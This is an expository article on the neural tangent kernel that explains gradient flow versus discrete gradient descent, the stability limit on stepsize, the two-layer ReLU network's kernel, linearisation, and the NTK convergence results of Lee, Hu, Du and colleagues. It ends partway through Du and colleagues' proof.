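# The neural tangent kernel at the start of training, and how large a stepsize its analysis allows

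## Gradient descent, stepsize and the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that describes how a neural network's outputs change as gradient descent trains it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Theorists adopted it quickly because it makes the training of very wide networks much easier to analyze. When such a network is suitably scaled, its kernel barely changes during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. The description is exact when the training steps are infinitely small, but real steps have a finite size, and most of the convergence proofs that followed covered only very small ones.

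### Gradient descent and gradient flow

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x, with a long list of adjustable numbers θ, the weights. Training looks for weights that make a loss L(θ) small, where the loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels of n training examples. Gradient descent repeats one update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights in the opposite direction. The stepsize η, or learning rate, controls how far they move. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from small random batches of examples (stochastic gradient descent), but most of the theory concerns the plain version, which uses every example at every step.

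Let η shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, and the sequence of weights turns into a smooth curve. This is gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Taking k steps of gradient descent with stepsize η corresponds to following gradient flow for time kη. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, describe gradient descent as Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, applied to gradient flow. The flow is far easier to analyse. Along it, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so the loss can never increase.

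Gradient flow is easier to analyze than gradient descent because it leaves out the discrete steps. Without them, a theorem about the flow gives no running time. The flow has no meaningful stepsize either, since multiplying the gradient by a constant changes the speed of the weights but not their path. It also cannot overshoot, whereas a finite step goes straight where the flow would curve and may land on the far side of a valley in the loss.

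How far gradient descent drifts from the flow depends on the curvature of the loss. Elkabetz and Cohen worked out how small η must be for gradient descent to stay within a fixed distance of the flow up to time t. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero), the bound does not depend on t. If the loss is merely convex, the bound shrinks like 1/t, and if it is non-convex, the bound can shrink exponentially. Neural network losses are non-convex, but Elkabetz and Cohen also proved that for a class of networks including those with ReLU activations (defined below), started near zero, the flow follows a "roughly convex" path. In their experiments on simple networks, gradient descent at conventional stepsizes stayed close to the flow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found a much worse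 match on practical architectures. Most of the gap opened once the curvature had grown too large for the stepsize. The results are compatible, since the good match depends on conditions that often stop holding during ordinary training.

### Squared loss, logistic loss, sums and averages

Two losses cover nearly everything that follows. For regression, where the labels yᵢ are real numbers, the usual choice is squared loss:

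L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

For classification into two classes, with labels +1 and −1, it is logistic loss:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)))

The product yᵢ f(xᵢ) is positive when the output has the right sign, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the product grows, without ever reaching zero. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to a prediction is proportional to the error, so a prediction that overshoots badly gets an even larger correction. The slope of the logistic loss in yᵢ f(xᵢ), by contrast, always lies between −1 and 0, so the gradient with respect to any one prediction is bounded, which matters a great deal once steps become large.

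The first formula above sums the loss over the examples, and the second averages it. Both conventions are common. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) sum a squared loss in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, while Ji and Telgarsky (2019) average a logistic loss in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) use the sum in their equations and the average in their plots. With n examples, the summed loss has a gradient n times as large, so a stepsize of η on the average gives the same update as η/n on the sum. Whether a stepsize counts as small therefore depends on the convention. With 50,000 examples, a stepsize of 1 on the average is equivalent to 0.00002 on the sum.

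### The descent lemma

Classical optimisation has a standard answer to how large a step is safe. Suppose the gradient is β-Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change faster than β times the distance moved:

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

For a twice-differentiable loss this amounts to a limit on curvature: no eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, exceeds β in size. The loss around any point θ then lies below a parabola whose curvature is β:

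L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (β/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Put the gradient descent update in place of θ′, and the descent lemma follows:

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η (1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

The bracket is positive when η is below 2/β, so any such stepsize lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L‖²/(2β), as in *Convex Optimization* (2014). Some treatments, such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), state the lemma only for stepsizes up to 1/β, so a paper that refers to "the classical condition" may mean either η < 2/β or η ≤ 1/β. The lemma also implies a weak kind of convergence. If the loss is bounded below, the drops cannot add up to more than the gap between the initial loss and that bound, so the gradients must become small.

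A quadratic in one variable shows where the 2 comes from. Take L(x) = ½ax² with a > 0. Its curvature is a everywhere, its gradient is ax, and the update is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa) xₜ

When η is below 1/a, x approaches the minimum from one side, and at 1/a it reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/a and 2/a, each step crosses the minimum but ends closer to it than before. Above 2/a, each step ends further away. Gradient flow on the same function gives x(t) = x(0)e^(−at), which converges for any positive a, so the instability comes from taking finite steps.

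In several dimensions, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-variable problem. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, so the stepsize η must stay below 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8 and the flat one by 0.91, and both shrink toward zero. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the flat coordinate converges slightly faster, but the steep one grows to about 38 times its starting size in twenty steps. The steepest direction therefore limits the stepsize, even though the flattest determines how long convergence takes.

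Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) point out in *Self-Stabilization* that the limit 2/β is exact for a quadratic. For other functions it is only a sufficient condition, so a larger stepsize is not guaranteed to reduce the loss but may still do so. For neural networks, β is also hard to determine. Curvature varies from place to place, and in networks with ReLU activations the gradient jumps, so no finite β holds everywhere. A proof therefore needs another way to control the loss near the path that training takes.

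### A two-layer network

Much of the theory uses one small model, and it is simple enough to compute with by hand. It has m neurons in a single hidden layer:

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x), with r running from 1 to m

The function σ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each weight vector wᵣ is initially drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Each output weight aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed, so training changes only the wᵣ, collected in the matrix W. Each input vector has length one. Du and colleagues use this set-up with squared loss, and Ji and Telgarsky use it with logistic loss.

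At the start of training, the m terms have random signs, so their sum grows like √m. The factor 1/√m therefore keeps the output of order one at any width. It also limits each neuron's influence on the output to order 1/√m.

The NTK parameterisation writes this factor into the formula. The standard parameterisation, which practitioners generally use, omits it and draws smaller starting weights instead. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) compare the two for a network with one hidden layer in their survey *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The output weights have variance 1/m in the standard form, while in the NTK form they have variance 1 and the sum is multiplied by 1/√m. Both forms give the same distribution of functions before training, but their gradients differ, so the same stepsize has a different effect in each. Comparing stepsizes between them requires a conversion that depends on the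 width.

### The kernel as an inner product of gradients

For any network, the NTK takes two inputs and returns the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

If a small update moves the weights along ∇f(x′) to raise the output at x′, the output at x rises by K(x, x′) per unit of step. A large value means that learning about x′ carries over strongly to x. A tutorial by RBC Borealis explains that "tangent" comes from the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights, and "kernel" from treating the gradient as a fixed set of features of the input, like the fixed features in older kernel methods.

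For the two-layer network the calculation takes two lines. The gradient with respect to one neuron's weights is

∂f(x)/∂wᵣ = (1/√m) aᵣ x if wᵣ · x ≥ 0, and zero otherwise

(ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, and the formula simply picks a value there.) Multiply the gradients for two inputs, add over the neurons, and use aᵣ² = 1:

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x and x′)

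As the width grows, this fraction settles down to a probability: the chance that a random Gaussian vector makes a positive inner product with both inputs. If θ is the angle between them, the chance is (π − θ)/(2π). Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, accordingly write the infinite-width kernel as

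K∞(x, x′) = (x · x′)(π − arccos(x · x′)) / (2π)

The limiting kernel equals 1/2 for an input paired with itself, since half of the neurons are active on it. It equals 1/6 for two inputs 60 degrees apart and zero for perpendicular inputs. At finite width the kernel is random because the starting weights are random, and Du and colleagues bound its typical distance from the limit by a quantity of order 1/√m. Training the output weights as well would add a second term to the kernel, the average over neurons of σ(wᵣ · x) σ(wᵣ · x′).

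### How the predictions move

The kernel earns its place through an equation for the network's predictions. Write uᵢ(t) for the output on training example i at time t. Under gradient flow on the summed squared loss, each weight vector moves as

dwᵣ/dt = Σⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ) ∂f(xⱼ)/∂wᵣ

By the chain rule, the prediction on example i moves as

duᵢ/dt = Σᵣ ⟨∂f(xᵢ)/∂wᵣ, dwᵣ/dt⟩ = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)(yⱼ − uⱼ)

Collect the kernel values for all pairs of training examples in an n × n matrix H(t), and the whole system fits on one line:

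du/dt = H(t)(y − u)

The weights now matter only through H(t). Suppose two training inputs are 60 degrees apart in a very wide network, and the first prediction is too low by 1 while the second is correct. The first prediction then rises at rate 1/2, and the second rises above its correct value at rate 1/6 because the two inputs share active neurons. The second moves back later, once its own error outweighs the effect of the first error.

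Nothing here depended on the width or on the particular network. The same derivation works for any model with differentiable outputs, and for other losses one replaces y − u by minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the predictions. For averaged logistic loss that gives

duᵢ/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) yⱼ / (1 + exp(yⱼuⱼ))

The kernel H generally changes during training because it depends on the weights. For an ordinary network, the equation is therefore no easier to solve than the original problem.

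### From infinitely small steps to real ones

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks of any depth in the NTK parameterisation, letting the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. In that limit the kernel at the start of training is deterministic, and for smooth activations it stays constant over any fixed training time. With H constant, the prediction equation for squared loss is linear and has an explicit solution. Du and colleagues reached a related result the same year for the two-layer ReLU network, at large but finite width and for unlimited training time.

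The theorem of Jacot and colleagues concerns gradient flow, but their experiments used discrete steps. In one, they trained networks of depth four for 200 steps at a stepsize of 1.0. The kernel grew visibly during training at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. In another experiment, the narrower networks converged faster. They suggested that the kernel's growth might be the reason, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the stepsize by it. They added that wide networks, whose kernels change less, could in principle be trained with larger stepsizes, but they did not work out how large.

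Du and colleagues described gradient flow as a "stepping stone" to the analysis of discrete steps, but most of the proofs that cover discrete steps require tiny stepsizes. According to Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, the majority of NTK analyses assume a stepsize that tends to zero as some other quantity, such as the target error or the degree of overparameterisation, becomes more demanding. Practitioners use larger stepsizes. In one of the 2021 experiments by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, a stepsize η small enough to keep the curvature below 2/η throughout training needed 3,700 iterations, while a larger one needed 1,000. They judged such small stepsizes completely unreasonable for standard networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The kernel may also change during training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*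 (2025) reports that larger stepsizes align it more closely with the targets, an effect that no fixed kernel can reproduce. It is therefore unclear how much of the kernel analysis still holds at the stepsizes people use.

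## How a fixed kernel predicts the start of training

If the kernel matrix keeps its starting value, H₀, throughout training, the prediction equation for squared loss has an exact solution for both finite steps and gradient flow. The solution gives the error after any number of steps and how large the stepsize can be before the error starts to grow. For a real network, this solution is an approximation that improves with width.

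### The linearised network

One model has an exactly fixed kernel. It is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights, around their starting values θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This linearised network is linear in its weights, but it is still a complicated function of the input x because the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is. Its gradient with respect to the weights, and therefore its kernel, stays the same as the weights change. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) points out that, conversely, a differentiable model has a constant tangent kernel only if it is linear in its weights. Asking whether a network's kernel stays fixed therefore amounts to asking whether the network behaves like its linearisation.

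### Exponential decay under gradient flow

Let ε = u − y be the list of errors on the n training examples. With a fixed kernel and summed squared loss, gradient flow gives

dε/dt = −H₀ε, and so ε(t) = e^(−H₀t) ε(0)

H₀ is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and none of its eigenvalues is negative. The matrix exponential multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by e^(−λt), independently of the other parts. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If an eigenvalue is zero, the part of the error along its eigenvector never changes.

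In the earlier example of two training inputs 60 degrees apart, with kernel entries 1/2 and 1/6, the eigenvalues are 2/3 for errors that are equal on the two examples and 1/3 for errors that are equal and opposite. The initial error, −1 on the first example and 0 on the second, is an even mixture of both patterns. The equal part decays faster, so the second prediction overshoots, peaking at 0.125 above its correct value at about t = 2.1.

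The solution also covers inputs outside the training set. Write k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and the n training inputs. Lee and colleagues give the prediction at time t as

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ H₀⁻¹ (I − e^(−H₀t)) (y − u(0))

where f₀(x) is the starting output and I is the identity matrix. They give a similar formula for the weights. Both need only the outputs and gradients at the start, so one can compute the state of the linearised network at any time without training it. Cross-entropy, the many-class version of logistic loss, has no such formula, and for that loss Lee and colleagues solve the differential equation numerically.

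### Finite steps and the stability limit

Discrete gradient descent on the linearised network is just as easy to solve. One step changes the error from εₖ to

εₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH₀) εₖ, and so εₖ = (I − ηH₀)ᵏ ε₀

Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where gradient flow over the same time would multiply it by e^(−ηλ). (Lee and colleagues' printed rule for converting their flow formulas to discrete steps has a stray "1 −". The correct replacement for e^(−ηλt) after t steps is (1 − ηλ)^t.) *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) derives the same expression and keeps a separate term for the gap between this idealised model and a finite network.

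As with a quadratic loss, a part of the error shrinks only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. The largest eigenvalue is again the tightest constraint, which gives the stability limit

η < 2/λ_max

This limit is another form of the descent lemma's limit. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients for the n examples. The kernel matrix is JJᵀ, and the Hessian of the linearised network's squared loss is JᵀJ. They have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so λ_max is also the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If the loss is an average over the examples instead of a sum, the limit becomes 2n/λ_max.

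Lee and colleagues use a slightly lower threshold, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Below it, the part of the error with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks slowest, and each step reduces every part to at most 1 − ηλ_min times its previous size. Between the two thresholds the error still converges, but the part along the top eigenvector shrinks slowest because it overshoots so far at each step. The lower threshold is the stepsize with the best guaranteed convergence rate. The two thresholds nearly coincide when λ_max is much larger than λ_min.

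An example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.5 shows all the cases. The stability limit is 2/4 = 0.5, and the lower threshold is 2/(4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.444. In the table, both parts of the error start at 1, and gradient flow runs for the same total time as ten discrete steps.

| Stepsize | Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Error after 10 steps | Error under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
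| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.078 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −1.4 | 29 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.050 |

At η = 0.1, gradient descent stays fairly close to the flow. At η = 0.45 it still converges, but it no longer resembles the flow along the top eigenvector. The error there changes sign at every step and shrinks by only a fifth, while the flow would remove most of it. Because this stepsize is just above 0.444, the error along the top eigenvector now shrinks more slowly than the other part. Gradient descent still needs only 21 steps to bring both parts below 1% of their starting size, compared with 90 at η = 0.1. Convergence requires only that ηλ_max be below 2, but following the flow closely requires it to be well below 1.

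At η = 0.6, the flow still converges but gradient descent diverges. If the error along the top eigenvector starts at 0.01 instead of 1, the loss falls for seven steps before it rises. A falling loss over the first few steps therefore doesn't prove that a stepsize is below the limit.

### Why width freezes the kernel

These predictions are exact for the linearised network. A real network follows them only if its gradients change little during training, and large width keeps that change small.

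In the two-layer network with m neurons, the gradient of the output with respect to one neuron's weights is of order 1/√m. Over all of training, gradient descent also moves those weights by order 1/√m. Each neuron therefore changes the output by about 1/m, the product of the two, and the m changes can add up to order one. With a million neurons, a typical weight moves by about a thousandth while the output moves to its label.

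Liu and colleagues argue that it is wrong to explain the fixed kernel by how little the weights move, because that depends on how one measures movement. The squared movements of m weights, each of order 1/m, add up to something of order one, so the Euclidean distance from the starting weights to the final ones does not shrink as the network gets wider. It cannot shrink because it is at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient norm, and that ratio does not shrink with width.

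What does shrink is the curvature of the output. Within a distance R of the start, the Taylor expansion is off by at most ½MR², where M is the largest norm, in that region, of the Hessian of the output (not of the loss). For a two-layer network with a smooth activation σ and a one-dimensional input x, Liu and colleagues work it out directly. No second derivative mixes two neurons, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries

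(1/√m) aᵣ σ″(wᵣx) x²

The norm of a diagonal matrix is the size of its largest entry, which here is of order 1/√m. The squared norm of the gradient, by contrast, is a sum over all the neurons:

(1/m) Σᵣ σ′(wᵣx)² x²

and this stays of order one at any width. Both expressions start from the same small factor 1/√m, but the gradient accumulates m contributions while the Hessian's norm picks out only the largest. Over a distance of order one, the network therefore departs from its linearisation by an amount of order 1/√m. Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with m as the width of the narrowest hidden layer. It holds within any fixed distance of the starting weights.

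In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check a fixed-kernel convergence proof. The proof's Taylor argument works with Euclidean distance but fails if one measures movement by the largest change in any single neuron, because the relevant norm of the Hessian then grows like √m. The verified theorem covers gradient flow on two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations. For datasets of 16 or 32 examples, it requires between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ neurons.

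Kernels change very little at far smaller widths, so most of that requirement probably comes from slack in the proof. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink at zero, so the Hessian argument does not apply to it directly. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) isolates what happens at the kinks by training only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. The kernel for two inputs is then proportional to the fraction of neurons active on both, and it changes only when a neuron switches on or off.

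Chaudhari and Moura used 30 training examples, 3,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent and a stepsize of 1/λ_max, half the stability limit. As the width rose from 256 to 16,384, the number of neurons that switched per input rose from 32 to 231, but the fraction that switched fell from 12.5% to 1.4%. The relative change in the kernel fell from 0.065 to 0.0028. On test inputs, the gap between the trained network and its linearised version fell from 17% to 1.5% of the change that training produced. The problem is small and artificial, with inputs in only five dimensions, but the fixed kernel described training well even though the steps were not tiny.

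Width is not the only way to get a nearly fixed kernel. To fit its labels, a network has to move a distance of roughly its initial error divided by its gradient norm, and over that distance the gradient changes in proportion to the Hessian. The relative change in the gradient is therefore about

(initial error) × (norm of Hessian) / (norm of gradient)²

Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach proposed this criterion for what they called lazy training, and the blog post *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* derives it informally. Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a large number α divides the ratio of Hessian to squared gradient by α. If the model's output starts at zero, the initial error stays the same, and the model becomes nearly linear over the range it needs to fit the labels, even if it has a single weight. Liu and colleagues object that this mechanism differs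 from the one in wide networks. Scaling the output up by α is equivalent to scaling the labels down by α, whereas in the usual NTK setting the labels and outputs are both of order one.

### The role of a linear output layer

The networks so far end in a plain weighted sum. Suppose instead that a non-linear function φ acts on the output f. The kernel of the new network, for an input paired with itself, is

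φ′(f(x))² K(x, x)

During training, f(x) moves from its random starting value to a value that fits the label. This change is of order one however wide the network is, so φ′ generally changes by order one too, and the kernel changes with it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 synthetic data points in three classes, with networks of 30 to a million neurons. They used a softmax, which turns a list of outputs into probabilities, and computed one kernel for the outputs before the softmax and another for the probabilities after it. As the width grew, the kernel before the softmax became nearly constant, while the kernel after it changed substantially at every width. Both kernels came from the same training run, with identical weights at every step, so small movements of the weights alone cannot explain a fixed kernel. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also breaks the scaling. When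 the other hidden layers had 10,000 neurons, the kernel changed less and less as this bottleneck was widened from 3 neurons to 1,000.

Training can succeed even when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough stepsize still converges exponentially under squared loss when φ acts on the output of a sufficiently wide network, provided that the slope of φ stays away from zero. Convergence requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay positive throughout training, which is a weaker condition than a constant kernel.

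For classification there is a simple way around the problem, which is to count the softmax as part of the loss. The network then has a linear output layer again. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, take this route and prove that under gradient flow the outputs before the softmax stay close to those of the linearised network at all times. The gap is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem needs either a penalty on the distance from the starting weights or targets that give every class some positive probability. (In the second case, the guarantee for an ordinary softmax ignores a shift common to all the outputs, which does not affect the probabilities.)

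Training on ordinary class labels without a penalty meets neither condition. The loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never converge and eventually move too far for the linearisation to hold. In experiments with cross-entropy, Lee and colleagues found that the outputs of the network and its linearisation could differ greatly late in training, and that this gap appeared later in wider networks.

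### A guarantee for the whole of training

The Hessian argument describes a region around the starting weights, and something else has to show that training stays inside it. Lee and colleagues had proved this for squared loss in 2019. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns fully connected networks with hidden layers of equal width m. It assumes that the infinite-width kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue and that η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), computed from that same matrix. As m grows, with probability as close to one as desired, the following all stay of order 1/√m for the whole of training:

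- the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation, at any input of length at most one
- the distance of the weights from their starting values, divided by √m
- the change in the kernel matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries

The second line divides by √m, so the distance itself stays bounded but does not vanish, in agreement with Liu and colleagues.

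In the NTK parameterisation, the allowed stepsize does not depend on the width m. In the standard parameterisation, the unscaled kernel is larger by a factor of m, so the theorem holds with the stepsize divided by m.

The proof uses the stepsize condition only once, to show that each step of the idealised model multiplies the error by at most 1 − ηλ_min. The real kernel differs from the ideal one because the starting weights are random and because the kernel drifts during training. Lee and colleagues allow ηλ_min/3 for each effect, which leaves a factor of 1 − ηλ_min/3. The error therefore still shrinks geometrically, so the total movement of the weights is a convergent sum, and for large m it is too small to invalidate the estimate. The threshold 2/(λ_min + λ_max) is a convenience, and the method's actual limit is the stability limit, 2/λ_max. For any fixed stepsize below that limit, the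 idealised error still shrinks by a constant factor, so the same argument works with a different allowance and a larger width.

The theorem is limited to activations with a Lipschitz derivative, which include tanh but not ReLU. It holds for a fixed dataset as the width grows, with constants that can depend on the data, so it does not give the width a particular network needs. Lee and colleagues prove convergence and the stability of the kernel for discrete steps, but they write out the comparison with the linearised network only for gradient flow, adding that discrete steps can be handled similarly. Finite-width convergence proofs provide some of the missing quantities but require much smaller stepsizes.

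### What Lee and colleagues measured

To check the rates, Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and a range of widths m on 128 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained each network for 2¹⁷ steps (about 131,000) with η = 1.0. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the layers between them. The kernel's relative change fell faster than the theorem's upper bound of 1/√m, at a rate closer to 1/m.

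Another experiment tested the closed-form solution on a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained with η = 0.01 to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images from 256 examples. The formulas closely predicted the network's outputs, a sample of its individual weights, and its training and test losses. Predictions were better with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues explain that, at finite width, the random start puts the kernel about 1/√m away from its limit, while training moves it by only about 1/m.

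The agreement also held in more realistic set-ups. A wide residual network with 1,024 channels and its linearisation had similar loss and accuracy curves when both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with momentum, batches of eight and η = 1.0. In a separate comparison using 32 to 4,096 examples, the gap between networks and their linearisations grew with the number of examples and shrank with width. A width that keeps this gap small for 128 examples may therefore be too small for thousands.

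These experiments are much better evidence about width than about stepsize. Lee and colleagues state that they chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time approximation to hold well. Whether a stepsize of 1.0 is large depends on its product with the largest eigenvalue, after allowing for whether the loss is a sum or an average. Gradient flow is accurate in every direction only where that product is well below 1, as in the η = 0.1 rows of the table. Close agreement at such small values does not show whether a real network also follows its linearisation near the stability limit, where the linearised network no longer follows gradient flow. Lee and colleagues list networks trained with large learning rates among the cases still to be understood.

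### Early training at ordinary widths

A fixed kernel can describe the first steps of training even when the network is not enormously wide. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that a two-layer network of modest width begins by learning almost the same function as a much simpler model. When only the first layer is trained, that model is linear in the inputs, with a constant offset, whereas the linearised network is linear only in its weights.

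The reason lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data. If inputs have d roughly independent coordinates and d is large, almost any two of them are nearly perpendicular. Let s be the inner product of two such inputs after scaling them to length one. For the two-layer ReLU network, expanding the infinite-width kernel around s = 0 gives

s(π − arccos s)/(2π) ≈ s/4 + s²/(2π)

The leading term, s/4, is the kernel of a linear model. The next term is small and varies so little between pairs of inputs that a constant can replace it. The expansion fails when an input is paired with itself, where s = 1, but those entries lie on the diagonal of the kernel matrix and shift its eigenvalues by at most a constant. The largest eigenvalue of the linear kernel is of order n/d, which is much larger than that shift when there are many more examples than dimensions.

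For the first layer, Hu and colleagues require both the width and the number of examples to exceed roughly d^(1+α), for some small positive constant α. The width can therefore be much smaller than the number of examples, as it usually is in practice. Under these conditions, the network and the linear model stay close for about (d log d)/η steps, up to a constant factor. The average squared difference between their predictions on the training data is at most on the order of a negative power of d. If the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction, that many steps is enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit.

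The theorem allows stepsizes within a constant factor of the stability limit. Hu and colleagues average the loss over the examples and require η to be at most a small constant times d. The largest eigenvalue is of order n/d, so the stability limit for the averaged loss, 2n/λ_max, is also of order d. The allowed stepsize is also within a constant factor of the limit when only the output layer is trained. For ReLU, that layer's kernel has an eigenvalue of order n, which lowers the stability limit to order one, and Hu and colleagues require η to be below a small constant.

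In an experiment with 50-dimensional random inputs, Hu and colleagues trained a network of width 256 on 20,000 examples. Its training and test losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's for about 1,000 steps. After that, the network kept improving, but the linear model had reached its optimum. They also tried two deeper networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, on CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. Their theorems do not cover these cases, but the test losses again almost matched the linear model's for about 1,000 steps.

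A fixed kernel can also learn non-linear functions, only more slowly, along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, so the later improvement does not by itself show that the kernel has changed. But the theorem holds even if the kernel changes after the early phase, and Hu and colleagues note that at practical widths it usually moves far from its starting value.

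## The standard convergence proof and where it needs a small stepsize

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent can bring the training loss of a finite ReLU network to zero. Their theorem covers the two-layer network described earlier, with summed squared loss and labels of bounded size. Unlike the theorem by Lee and colleagues, it gives an explicit width and allows an activation with a kink. But it requires a stepsize of order λ₀/n², where λ₀ is the least eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. The proof has two versions, one for gradient flow and one for discrete steps, and the small stepsize appears only in the second.

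### The least eigenvalue of the limiting kernel

Let H∞ be the n × n matrix of infinite-width kernel values on the training inputs. The proof requires its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ to be positive. If two inputs are identical, two rows of H∞ are identical and λ₀ is zero. This makes sense because no network can give one input two different labels. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

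Their argument shows that the infinite-width kernel has no zero eigenvalue if no two inputs are parallel. The kernel's feature for an input x is a function of a weight vector w. It equals x when w · x ≥ 0 and the zero vector otherwise, so it jumps by x across the hyperplane perpendicular to x and is constant everywhere else. If the kernel had a zero eigenvalue, some combination of the n features, with coefficients α₁, …, αₙ that are not all zero, would be zero for almost every w. But if no two inputs are parallel, their hyperplanes all differ, and the hyperplane of xᵢ contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near that point only the i-th feature jumps, so the other features cannot cancel the jump and αᵢ must be zero. The same holds for every i.

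The argument does not determine how large λ₀ is. Every diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and the smallest, λ₀, can't exceed that. λ₀ is 1/3 for the earlier pair of inputs 60 degrees apart, and about 0.003 for two inputs one degree apart. The required width contains a factor of 1/λ₀⁴, which is 81 for the first pair and about 15 billion for the second.

### Gradient flow near the starting weights

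With probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, every entry of the kernel matrix H(0) at the start of training lies within about √(log(n/δ)/m) of its limit. A width m of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) is enough to keep the whole matrix within λ₀/4 of its limit H∞.

After that, the kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off. Suppose every weight vector stays within a distance R of its starting value. Since the inputs have length one, wᵣ · xᵢ then changes by at most R, so neuron r can switch on input xᵢ only if |wᵣ(0) · xᵢ| is below R. The starting value wᵣ(0) · xᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable, so it falls within R of zero with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Du and Rangarajan (2022) explain in *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* that this gives the kernel matrix a kind of smoothness that ReLU lacks. Each neuron's slope jumps, but the random start spreads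 the jumps out, so a small movement of the weights triggers only a few of them.

Each kernel entry involves two inputs, so its expected change is at most 4R/√(2π). Du and colleagues add up all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The total change is then at most 4n²R/(√(2π)δ), which is below λ₀/4 if

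R = cδλ₀/n²

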